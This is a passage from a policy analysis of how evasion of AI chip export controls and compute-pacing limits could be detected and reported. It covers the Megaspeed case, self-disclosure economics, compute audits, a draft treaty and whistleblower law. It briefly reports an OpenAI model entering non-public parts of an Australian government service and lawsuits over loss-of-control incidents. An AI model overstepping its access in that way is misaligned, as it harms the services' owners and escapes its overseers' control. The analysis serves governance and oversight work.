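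According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Suppliers using that exemption must report each month which chips they sent, how many, when and to whom. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must also warn the recipient that renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold will require one. They must also ask about the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

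The monthly reports should show BIS where a shipment went, but they won't show whether the chips have moved since or what anyone is training on them.

| Situation | Compulsory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| A company's earlier statement to BIS is no longer true | Correct it in writing, immediately | |
| A seller learns that a customer diverted its chips | Stop dealing in those chips | Report the customer, for credit if the seller is ever penalised |
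| A company discovers its own violation | Stop it | Confess, for a lower penalty; deliberate silence can raise the penalty |
| A supplier uses the exemption for American recipients in the five countries | Report shipments every month | |
| A data centre rents Chinese companies more than the threshold | Obtain a licence | |
| A data centre suspects a customer of hiding a Chinese owner | Resolve the suspicion before continuing | Report the customer |

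Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying could amount to admitting a past violation, because BIS now holds that supplying chips for this kind of rental has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the claim more narrowly, as covering cases such as a Chinese company using more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this older rule to disclose the violation.

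Some cloud providers may reasonably have thought they were complying. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the new rule. A company that discloses a violation now would concede a legal point it might win in court.

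### Could cloud providers report training runs?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued and President Trump revoked in January 2025, told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. The November 2026 rule brings back the customer checks but not the duty to report training.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the order's approach to domestic customers. It compares cloud providers to banks, which must check who their customers are and help stop illicit payments. Providers would keep records of large customers' computing use, check them against what the customers had declared, and possibly cut off customers that broke the rules. This would address the weakness in the state AI laws, which rely on developers to report on themselves.

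Cloud providers already have much of the necessary information. Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic data on how the chips are running would probably let a provider distinguish training from inference and estimate the number of operations used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not tell what data the customer was training on or whether it had run a particular safety test.

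A customer could try to disguise its work, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to this as an unsolved technical problem. A customer could also divide its work among several providers, and detecting that would require providers to share records or a regulator to combine them. Some AI companies own their data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves. Others depend on a provider that has invested billions in them, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, and that provider would be reporting on its own investment. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use, but someone outside the company would still need to check its reporting.

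Other governments may collect some of this information. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Malaysian customs records could then be compared with the monthly reports that suppliers send to BIS.

### Bills that would turn "may" into "must"

The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) would change the optional part of the law most directly. The version introduced in 2025 would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location, and to tell BIS promptly about credible information that someone had diverted a chip, moved it from its authorised location or tampered with it. The distributor with 50 servers in Shanghai would have to report, provided it had exported them under a licence or other authorisation.

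A duty to report evasion works best when the seller can't avoid finding out about it. A company that has to report bad news but can't check where its chips are may prefer not to ask. Location checks would reveal where the chips are whether or not the company wanted to know.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner, would pay individuals who report chip-export violations a share of the resulting fines. Existing law gives companies that inform on others credit toward reducing their own penalties, but that doesn't help an engineer or warehouse manager who faces no penalty.

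The quickest way to pass any of these is to add it to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November, lawmakers were circulating possible additions that drew on the Chip Security Act and three other chip bills. It does not name the whistleblower bill among the four. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions, but neither the restrictions nor the defence bill had become law by early December. Similar provisions failed the year before. In her opening statement at a Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

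### The Megaspeed case

That hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies. The official dates below come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The account of Nvidia's dealings with the investigators comes from a New York Times report, described in NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*.

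- **2024:** BIS opened an investigation after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. Huang learned of it that year, by his account.
- **May 2025:** Investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
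- **August 2025:** Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS investigators to ask for a meeting, and they refused.
- **October 2025:** The New York Times reported that the US government was investigating Megaspeed.
- **Late 2025:** The Justice Department asked BIS to suspend its work and took over the case as a criminal investigation.
- **29 October 2026:** The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. He later acknowledged an affair.
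- **17 November 2026:** The two departments published their account of the investigation.
- **23 November 2026:** Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology.
- **3 December 2026:** Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee.

Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which the chips pass through several companies after Nvidia sells them, and insisted that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) also reports that Huang said Teter had added Megaspeed to the no-sell list after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections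 of its shipments.

According to the public record, BIS discovered the suspicious activity itself. Nvidia says it regularly shares information from the field with the authorities, but there is no public evidence that it reported Megaspeed before the investigators asked for its records. It may not have had to, because the law required it to report any suspicions only if one of its own statements to BIS had become untrue. If Nvidia did suspect diversion, the ban on dealing in smuggled goods gave it good reason to stop selling to Megaspeed, and it did stop.

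Nvidia's private list protected Nvidia but did not warn other suppliers, whereas an Entity List entry is public and applies to all of them. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* reports that other US agencies had proposed an entry for Megaspeed and that Commerce had not acted on it. Seventeen months passed between Nvidia's decision and the public listing. Prosecutors sometimes have good reason to keep a suspect off a public list, since a listing can prompt the suspect to hide evidence, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least the June 2025 inspection.

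The central allegation remains unproven. Megaspeed says that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations. Warren said at the hearing that its chips had reportedly turned up in data centres illegally, including a project in Shanghai. The Justice Department has not finished its investigation.

People also disagree about what Nvidia knew. Huang said he first suspected chip diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. But Nvidia had reason to look closely at a customer's next order after learning in 2024 that the government was investigating that customer, even though an investigation didn't prove that the customer had broken the law. Representative John Moolenaar, who helped question Huang and Teter in private that week, said their accounts of Megaspeed did not match, according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer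 contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. The two men also seem to have disagreed about who was responsible for export compliance. Huang named Teter, and Teter said it wasn't really him, according to Representative Gregory Meeks in Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. If that is right, an employee with evidence of smuggling might not have known whom to tell.

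The handover to the Justice Department is also in dispute. Teter wrote that a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, had allowed him to contact the investigators. Some investigators worried that this would compromise the case, since Nvidia might become a subject. Kessler told them to follow the regulations. Nothing published so far shows that Nvidia's email caused the handover or that the company received favourable treatment.

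### When does it pay to confess?

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explained why a violator might report itself and why a government should want it to. Let *p* be the probability that the authorities catch a firm that stays silent, *S* the penalty if they do, and *R* the reduced penalty for a firm that confesses. A firm that cares only about its average cost will confess when:

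R < p × S

If a firm has a 20% chance of being caught and would face a $50 million penalty, it can expect to pay $10 million on average by staying silent, so it gains by confessing if the reduced penalty is below $10 million. If the government sets the reduced penalty just under $10 million, it gets the confession and the firm still pays about what it would have expected to pay by hiding. The government also saves the cost of finding the violation. A cautious firm might accept a penalty slightly above $10 million in exchange for certainty.

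The limit falls if the firm also has to give up what it gained from the violation. Call the gain *G*, and suppose the firm loses it either by confessing or by being caught. Confessing now costs R + G, and silence costs p × (S + G) on average, so the firm confesses when:

R < p × S − (1 − p) × G

If the gain was $5 million, the limit drops from $10 million to $6 million. If the gain was $12.5 million, the limit is zero, and the firm would stay silent even if the government offered to waive the penalty.

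An insider who may talk raises a firm's chance of being caught. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an employee goes to the authorities, and an independent 20% chance that the authorities discover the violation some other way. The firm escapes only if neither happens, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, so its chance of being caught rises from 20% to 44%.

| Gain the firm would lose | Highest penalty at which it confesses, no insider | The same, with an insider who may talk |
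|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $22 million |
| $5 million | $6 million | $19.2 million |
| $12.5 million | Zero | $15 million |
| $20 million | None: it stays silent | $10.8 million |

Large conspiracies are therefore harder to keep quiet. If ten employees each independently had a 5% chance of talking, the chance of being caught would rise to 52%. Rewards and legal protection for informants would raise it further.

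By this measure, BIS's penalties look less generous to firms that confess than its encouragement to do so suggests. For a violation that is not egregious, the starting penalty is at most the full value of the transaction, or half of it if the firm confesses. For $100 million of chips, ignoring any gain, the firm would face up to $50 million if it confessed and up to $100 million if it were caught. On these figures, it should confess only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 50%. Before 2024, the starting penalties for the same transaction were $125,000 and $250,000. The new rule raised both figures by a factor of 400, which left the 50% threshold unchanged.

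Nearly all disclosures have ended without a penalty, in either a warning letter or no action, according to BIS statements that Troutman Pepper Locke cites. If the firm with $100 million of chips thought that disclosing carried a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million penalty and otherwise no penalty, disclosing would cost it $5 million on average. It would then do better financially to disclose even if its chance of being caught were only 20%. But BIS fined the engineering company Exyte $1.5 million even though Exyte had disclosed its unlicensed transfers to a factory of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

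The published figures fit the model but only weakly test it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *exporters under increasing pressure to disclose violations their own and others* reports that BIS began to resolve minor cases faster in 2022, and that this had not changed the number of disclosures by April 2023. The model would predict this, because a quicker warning letter hardly changes what a firm pays. The same law firm's *export regulations revised to encourage self disclosures* reports that by September 2024, after BIS had begun to count a failure to disclose against firms, significant disclosures had risen by nearly 30% and useful tips from industry by nearly 20%. BIS credited its new policies. But the United States also introduced sweeping controls on exports to Russia and on chips for China in 2022, so companies had more rules to break and more violations to disclose, and the number they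 did not disclose is unknown.

Individual fines don't show how much confessing reduces a penalty either. *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026) compares penalties of $500,000 and $1 million for two firms that confessed with $252.5 million for one that did not. The cases differed in size and seriousness, so confessing can't explain the whole gap. Total penalties have grown, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025. This growth should make staying silent riskier if firms expect it to continue.

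The model also explains why self-disclosure suits some violators much better than others. Exyte had misunderstood a rule and had a legitimate business to protect. A front company set up to smuggle chips would lose its whole business by confessing, and its managers could go to prison. BIS is more likely to learn about such a company from its own monitoring, a supplier or an employee.

A developer that secretly exceeded a cap on training would be closer to the front company, because its gain would be the model itself. Suppose the model is worth $1 billion and the agreement requires the developer to delete it. With a 20% chance of being caught, the developer would confess in return for a full waiver of the penalty only if the penalty for hiding was above $4 billion. If a possible informant raised that chance to 44%, a penalty of about $1.3 billion would be enough. Letting the developer keep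 the model under supervision would make confession easier, but it would also make secret training more tempting.

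## What do voluntary pacts and proposed agreements say about reporting?

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and governments signed three pacts on AI safety. None of them limits how much compute a developer may use for training, but they create channels that might one day carry reports of evasion. Researchers and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed limits, with more detailed ways of checking them.

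### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's new term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the pact as voluntary.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes each company's promise of four layers of checks. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

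Reports under the accord therefore stop at the company's board. Suppose an outside auditor found that a company had kept a large training run out of the records it showed its own safety team. The auditor would have to tell the board committee, which would have to make sure the company fixed the problem. Neither the auditor nor the committee would have to tell the government, the public or the other signatories. The directors would have some reason to act on a written warning, since shareholders could sue them for ignoring it, but those shareholders might also profit from the hidden run.

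Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that reported nothing, even to its board, would therefore face no penalty under it. The article also names several executives who attended without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Their decision not to sign matters for detection because both companies are cloud providers with usage records of the kind described earlier.

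The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor, and two auditors might treat the same omission differently. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write shared standards and accepted that Congress might later turn the four layers into law. Until then, companies only have to report to the government what existing laws require.

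### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A few days before the accord, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The phrase comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry used almost the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI".

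Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the U.S. side of the talks, has described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. But the published documents did not define "incident", name the officials who would staff the channel or explain what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash.

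The channel seems best suited to accidents. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that if AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, the two governments would have no clear way to establish that it wasn't a deliberate attack. Something similar happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, a prompt explanation from Washington could have mattered a great deal.

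A hidden training run is different because the government hiding it would have to report something it had done on purpose, and no agreement between the United States and China forbids large training runs. American officials could use the channel to ask about a suspicious data centre in China, but nothing published so far would oblige China to answer.

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September and scheduled the next for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued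 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither statement deals with the size or pace of training.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

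This is the only one of the three pacts in which companies promise to warn anyone outside the company. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, so an alert shared among the signatories might not reach two of the largest developers and the two governments with the most influence over AI.

| | White House accord | US-China channel | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Internal teams and outside auditors | Either government | Signatories |
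| What they report | Whether controls work, and problems they find | Serious incidents involving their own models | Serious incidents |
| Who receives it | The company's own board committee | The other government | Shared alerts |
| Deadline | None | Prompt, with no published time limit | None |
| If nobody reports | No legal penalty | No published consequence | No known penalty |
| Would it cover a hidden training run? | Only if an auditor treated it as a failure of the controls | Only if the governments counted it as an incident | Only if it caused a serious incident |

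### Amodei's proposals

Proposals for pacing AI progress would give companies specific commitments to evade. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out a three-step plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who would check that the companies kept their commitments and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Democratic governments would also seek whatever agreement with authoritarian ones they could verify. Amodei regards the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace.

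In November, Amodei followed this with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limits include the 60-to-90-day wait, described earlier, before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

A company could easily break such a waiting period without hiding any chips. It could finish training a model, declare it correctly, and quietly let its researchers start using it on the second day. The location of the chips and the size of the training run would match the declaration, so only a record of what the chips did after training would reveal the violation.

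Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes what an auditor would have to rule out in a case like this. The company might run the restricted model on its internal systems, or it might release the model to customers, have the customer version do AI research, and bring the results back inside. It might also use a rival's model, or run its own on computers the auditor doesn't know about. Lifland concludes, with medium confidence, that nearly any pacing rule short of switching off the chips requires a full account of a company's compute.

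### How a compute disclosure would work

Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between activities such as AI research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. An auditor would have to confirm that the computers it can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no others. Lifland would like the totals to be public but does not consider this essential.

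Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn the idea into a procedure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the hours used, the type of chip and who ran the job. For customer traffic, it also records the model and the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company converts different chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent of an H100, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
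3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The published report would also list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Unlike most of the arrangements described so far, this would make unresolved suspicions public on a schedule, without anyone having to leak them or make a formal accusation. An honest company would sometimes have to publish embarrassing discrepancies that turned out to be clerical errors.

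Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated law with stronger penalties. They expect chief executives and boards would check their figures more carefully if they could be held liable for them. The California penalty of up to $1 million per violation is probably too small to have that effect on a company that spends billions on chips.

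### What a false entry would look like

Dean and Larsen give an example of a company that is not pacing itself. To extend their example, suppose the company relabels 10% of its compute as work for customers so that it appears to do less capabilities research than it does.

| Use of compute | Actual share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 21% | 31% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 4% |
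| Research on capabilities | 64% | 54% |
| Other research | 4% | 4% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The reported shares still add up to 100%, so the auditor would learn nothing from the totals but would learn more from the log. If the company has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, it has to account for 33.6 million chip-hours every two weeks, and the false entries cover about 3.4 million of them. Each false entry needs an account, a model and a number of tokens.

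If the company still reports accurate token counts, its service suddenly looks inefficient. Suppose each chip actually handles 10 million tokens an hour for customers. Dividing the same traffic by the inflated number of hours gives only 6.8 million. A new, slower model could also cause a drop like that, so the auditor would have reason to ask about it but couldn't yet conclude that the company had misreported its hours.

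The company could also invent tokens, but it would then need customers to attribute them to. The auditor could compare the log with bills and payments, or examine a random sample of entries chosen in proportion to their compute. In a sample of 30 customer entries, about ten would be false. If the company had relabelled only 1% of its compute, the sample would still have a 75% chance of including at least one false entry, though the auditor would have to recognise it. That would be harder where the company has promised not to store a customer's conversations, because there would be no transcripts to read.

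A larger company could gain more by cheating. At the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, 10% of this company's compute performs about 4 × 10^24 operations in two weeks. It would have to file 24 false reports in a row, over about 11 months, to hide a run of 10^26 operations. A company with a million H100-equivalents could hide the same run in five weeks using 10% of its compute.

Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method strong enough to verify a slowdown if a company is determined to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a million chips could still hide enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in eight weeks. Audits this accurate could confirm a large shift in a company's priorities, such as capabilities work falling from 66% to 20% in Dean and Larsen's example,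 but couldn't prove that the company had done no forbidden training runs.

A secret data centre would leave no false entry in the log. The log would account for every hour of the declared chips' use, and the auditor would have to find the undeclared chips through purchase records, electricity use or an informant.

### When reporting to rivals breaks the law

A fortnightly report on a company's compute would interest its competitors as much as its auditors, which is a problem under American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, meaning an agreement among competitors to produce less or to produce more slowly.

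Courts condemn the plainest agreements of this kind "per se", without asking whether the agreements did any good. Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save such an agreement. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Which approach a court uses would probably decide a case about pacing. In Holland & Knight's view, companies would be in a much better position if they invested jointly in safety research but set their own timetables than if they agreed to slow down together.

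Exchanging reports could increase the legal risk. Cartel members need to know whether the others are sticking to their quotas, and a court might decide that reports on each other's training runs serve the same purpose. Sharing information can be illegal even without an agreement to slow down. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told one another their recent prices on request.

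Courts generally worry less about information that is old or combined from several companies. But a report of suspected evasion is useful mainly because it is recent and identifies a company. If OpenAI learned that Anthropic's next training run was six weeks away, it could check whether Anthropic was honouring a pledge. It could also delay a product it would otherwise have hurried to release, which is the kind of weakening of competition that competition law exists to prevent.

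Amodei has acknowledged the difficulty and suggested that governments could mediate between companies or waive antitrust restrictions. Holland & Knight also recommends involving the government, and raises the possibility of a safe harbour, a law that would protect approved agreements. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. It ensures that courts judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. But it was written for companies that want to do research together, so applying it to companies that agree to do less research would stretch its purpose.

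The companies could reduce the risk by sending their detailed reports to an auditor or regulator, which would tell the others only whether each company had kept within the limit. This would keep launch dates and research plans from rivals, but it would not make an illegal agreement legal. A limit set by Congress would be much safer, because each company would be obeying the law and reporting to the government, not making an agreement with its competitors. Companies would still have to protect trade secrets and comply with export controls when they reported.

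### A draft treaty with a ban on large training runs

A treaty between governments would avoid most of the antitrust problem. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries to stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

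The draft treaty has two thresholds:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, training is prohibited.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP**, a developer needs approval, and the coalition monitors the run.

Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train freely. The ban would begin at a tenth of the amount that triggers Europe's notification duty, and would have covered models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to get more capability from each operation. Their proposal would let the coalition change both thresholds later.

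The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 35% utilisation, they would take three weeks to reach the lower threshold and almost six years to reach the upper one.

This rule would make violations much easier to prove. An inspector who found 200 undeclared H100s in a warehouse would not have to work out what anyone had trained on them, because having undeclared chips would already be a violation.

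Owners would have to declare their chips, and intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for undeclared ones. Besides the detection methods described earlier, the agencies could use challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a suspected site at short notice. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. An Executive Council above it would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

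The council's membership reflects who holds power, but it makes reporting awkward. If American intelligence suspected a secret Chinese data centre, it would bring the accusation to a council on which China held one of the two original seats. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by supporting independent verification by each of the two countries, so neither would have to rely entirely on the council or the technical body. Each could still reject the other's conclusions. The proposed responses to a violation range from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting a superintelligence project if necessary, and a government would want strong evidence before joining in the more extreme ones.

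Negotiators would have to set a reporting deadline based on how quickly a violation could happen. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s, costing about $31 million at 2025 prices, would reach the upper threshold in roughly five weeks. A cluster of 10,000 would reach it in a little over three days. A state that reported its suspicions within 15 days, the period California allows for most incident reports, could help stop the smaller run but would be much too late to stop the larger one.

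They would also have to decide whom to tell about a suspected violation. Telling only the accused country and the technical body would protect informants and give the country a chance to offer an innocent explanation. But smaller members of the coalition would be giving up large-scale AI training because they had been assured that everyone else had done the same. They might reasonably object to learning months later that the United States and China had known of a violation and settled it privately.

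Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as The Straits Times reported.

### Is Anthropic slowing down?

Much of the current debate about pacing concerns whether companies are keeping their voluntary promises. Anthropic has attracted particular scrutiny because it urges restraint while building some of the most capable models. One example is Tech Trenches' complaint about the company's delayed training run.

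Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but admits that being in the lead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record justifies the strategy of leading despite mistakes.

Even if Anthropic delays pretraining by the full six weeks it promised, its progress may slow by less than that. Lifland warns that if a company postpones training runs without slowing software research, improvements build up and can be used as soon as training resumes. A company's researchers could spend the six weeks running smaller experiments on the same chips. Disclosing the share of compute that goes to capabilities research would help show whether the company was slowing. A share that fell during the delay and stayed down would be evidence that it was. If the share held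 steady, the company could have kept its promise and still be moving almost as fast as before.

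## How do employees and outside evaluators bring evasion to light?

Satellite images and customs records can reveal a data centre and its chips, but not which model the chips are training or what the company told the regulator about it. People inside the project may know both. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites research from other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. These are shares of detected fraud, so they don't show how much went undetected.

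### What each insider can know

A researcher can estimate the size of a training run without counting any chips. For a language model, a standard approximation is:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers. For each token of text, the chips perform about two operations (FLOP) per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 45 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. A researcher who knows those two figures can tell that the run passed 10^26 FLOP, even without counting any reinforcement learning.

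Evasion is often a mismatch between what a company did and what it reported, and different people may know about each. A researcher who knows what the company did, for example, may never have seen what it declared.

| Role | Likely to know | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The model's size, data and purpose | What the company declared |
| Cluster operator | Which chips ran, for how long and on whose account | What a misleadingly labelled job was for |
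| Finance staff | Payments for chips, electricity and rented data centres | What anyone ran there |
| Compliance staff | What the company declared | Whether the engineers' figures were true |
| Outside auditor | The declaration and the records the company supplied | Anything missing from those records |

Finance staff are well placed to notice an undeclared site because its electricity bill would be large. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts. If a company breaks a promised waiting period, the best witnesses are the researchers already using the new model.

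### Which laws protect them?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier developers who report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to address it. The company may not punish these employees or use a contract to silence them. The attorney general has shown some willingness to act on such information. In November, California sued OpenAI over what it described as 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face hack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

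An employee's report must concern a violation of SB 53 or a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A hidden training run would qualify only if the employee had reason to believe that the company had also ignored its published safety framework, made a false statement about safety, or created a catastrophic risk. Ganz and Koch also object that the law covers only certain routes to catastrophe, and would prefer an open-ended list.

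SB 53 covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors or outside evaluators, and it probably doesn't cover a cluster operator or an accountant. An older statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, partly fills the gap. It protects any employee who reasonably believes the employer has broken a state or federal law or regulation, which would include export controls.

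European protection is broader. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, including a developer's failure to notify the Commission that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP. The directive covers contractors and people who work for contractors or suppliers, so it should cover most outside evaluators. Whistleblowers can report within the company or directly to an authority, and the AI Office runs an anonymous channel. An authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. But protection against retaliation comes from the national laws of EU member states, so an engineer in San Francisco could use the channel and be dismissed without any European court being able to reverse it.

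No US federal statute in force deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. Securities law protects employees who report that a company has misled its investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay informants 10% to 30% of large penalties. An employee might therefore be able to report a company whose prospectus described a delay that never happened, even though the broken pledge itself was not reportable. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets anyone give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It covers contractors and evaluators but doesn't stop a company from ending their contracts.

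The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the House has a companion bill. It would protect people who report any violation of federal law committed while developing or using AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. It apparently has not become law, and it will lapse with the other bills if Congress doesn't pass it before early January.

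| | Covers evasion of a compute rule? | Contractors and evaluators? | Going to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if it also breaks SB 53 or creates a catastrophic danger | No | No |
| California Labor Code | Yes, if the rule is state or federal law | Generally no | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes, for duties under the AI Act | Yes | Yes, under conditions |
| US securities law | Only if the company misled investors | Some contractors | No |
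| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes, if the rule is federal law | Contractors yes, evaluators less clearly | No |

### Mistakes, newspapers and money

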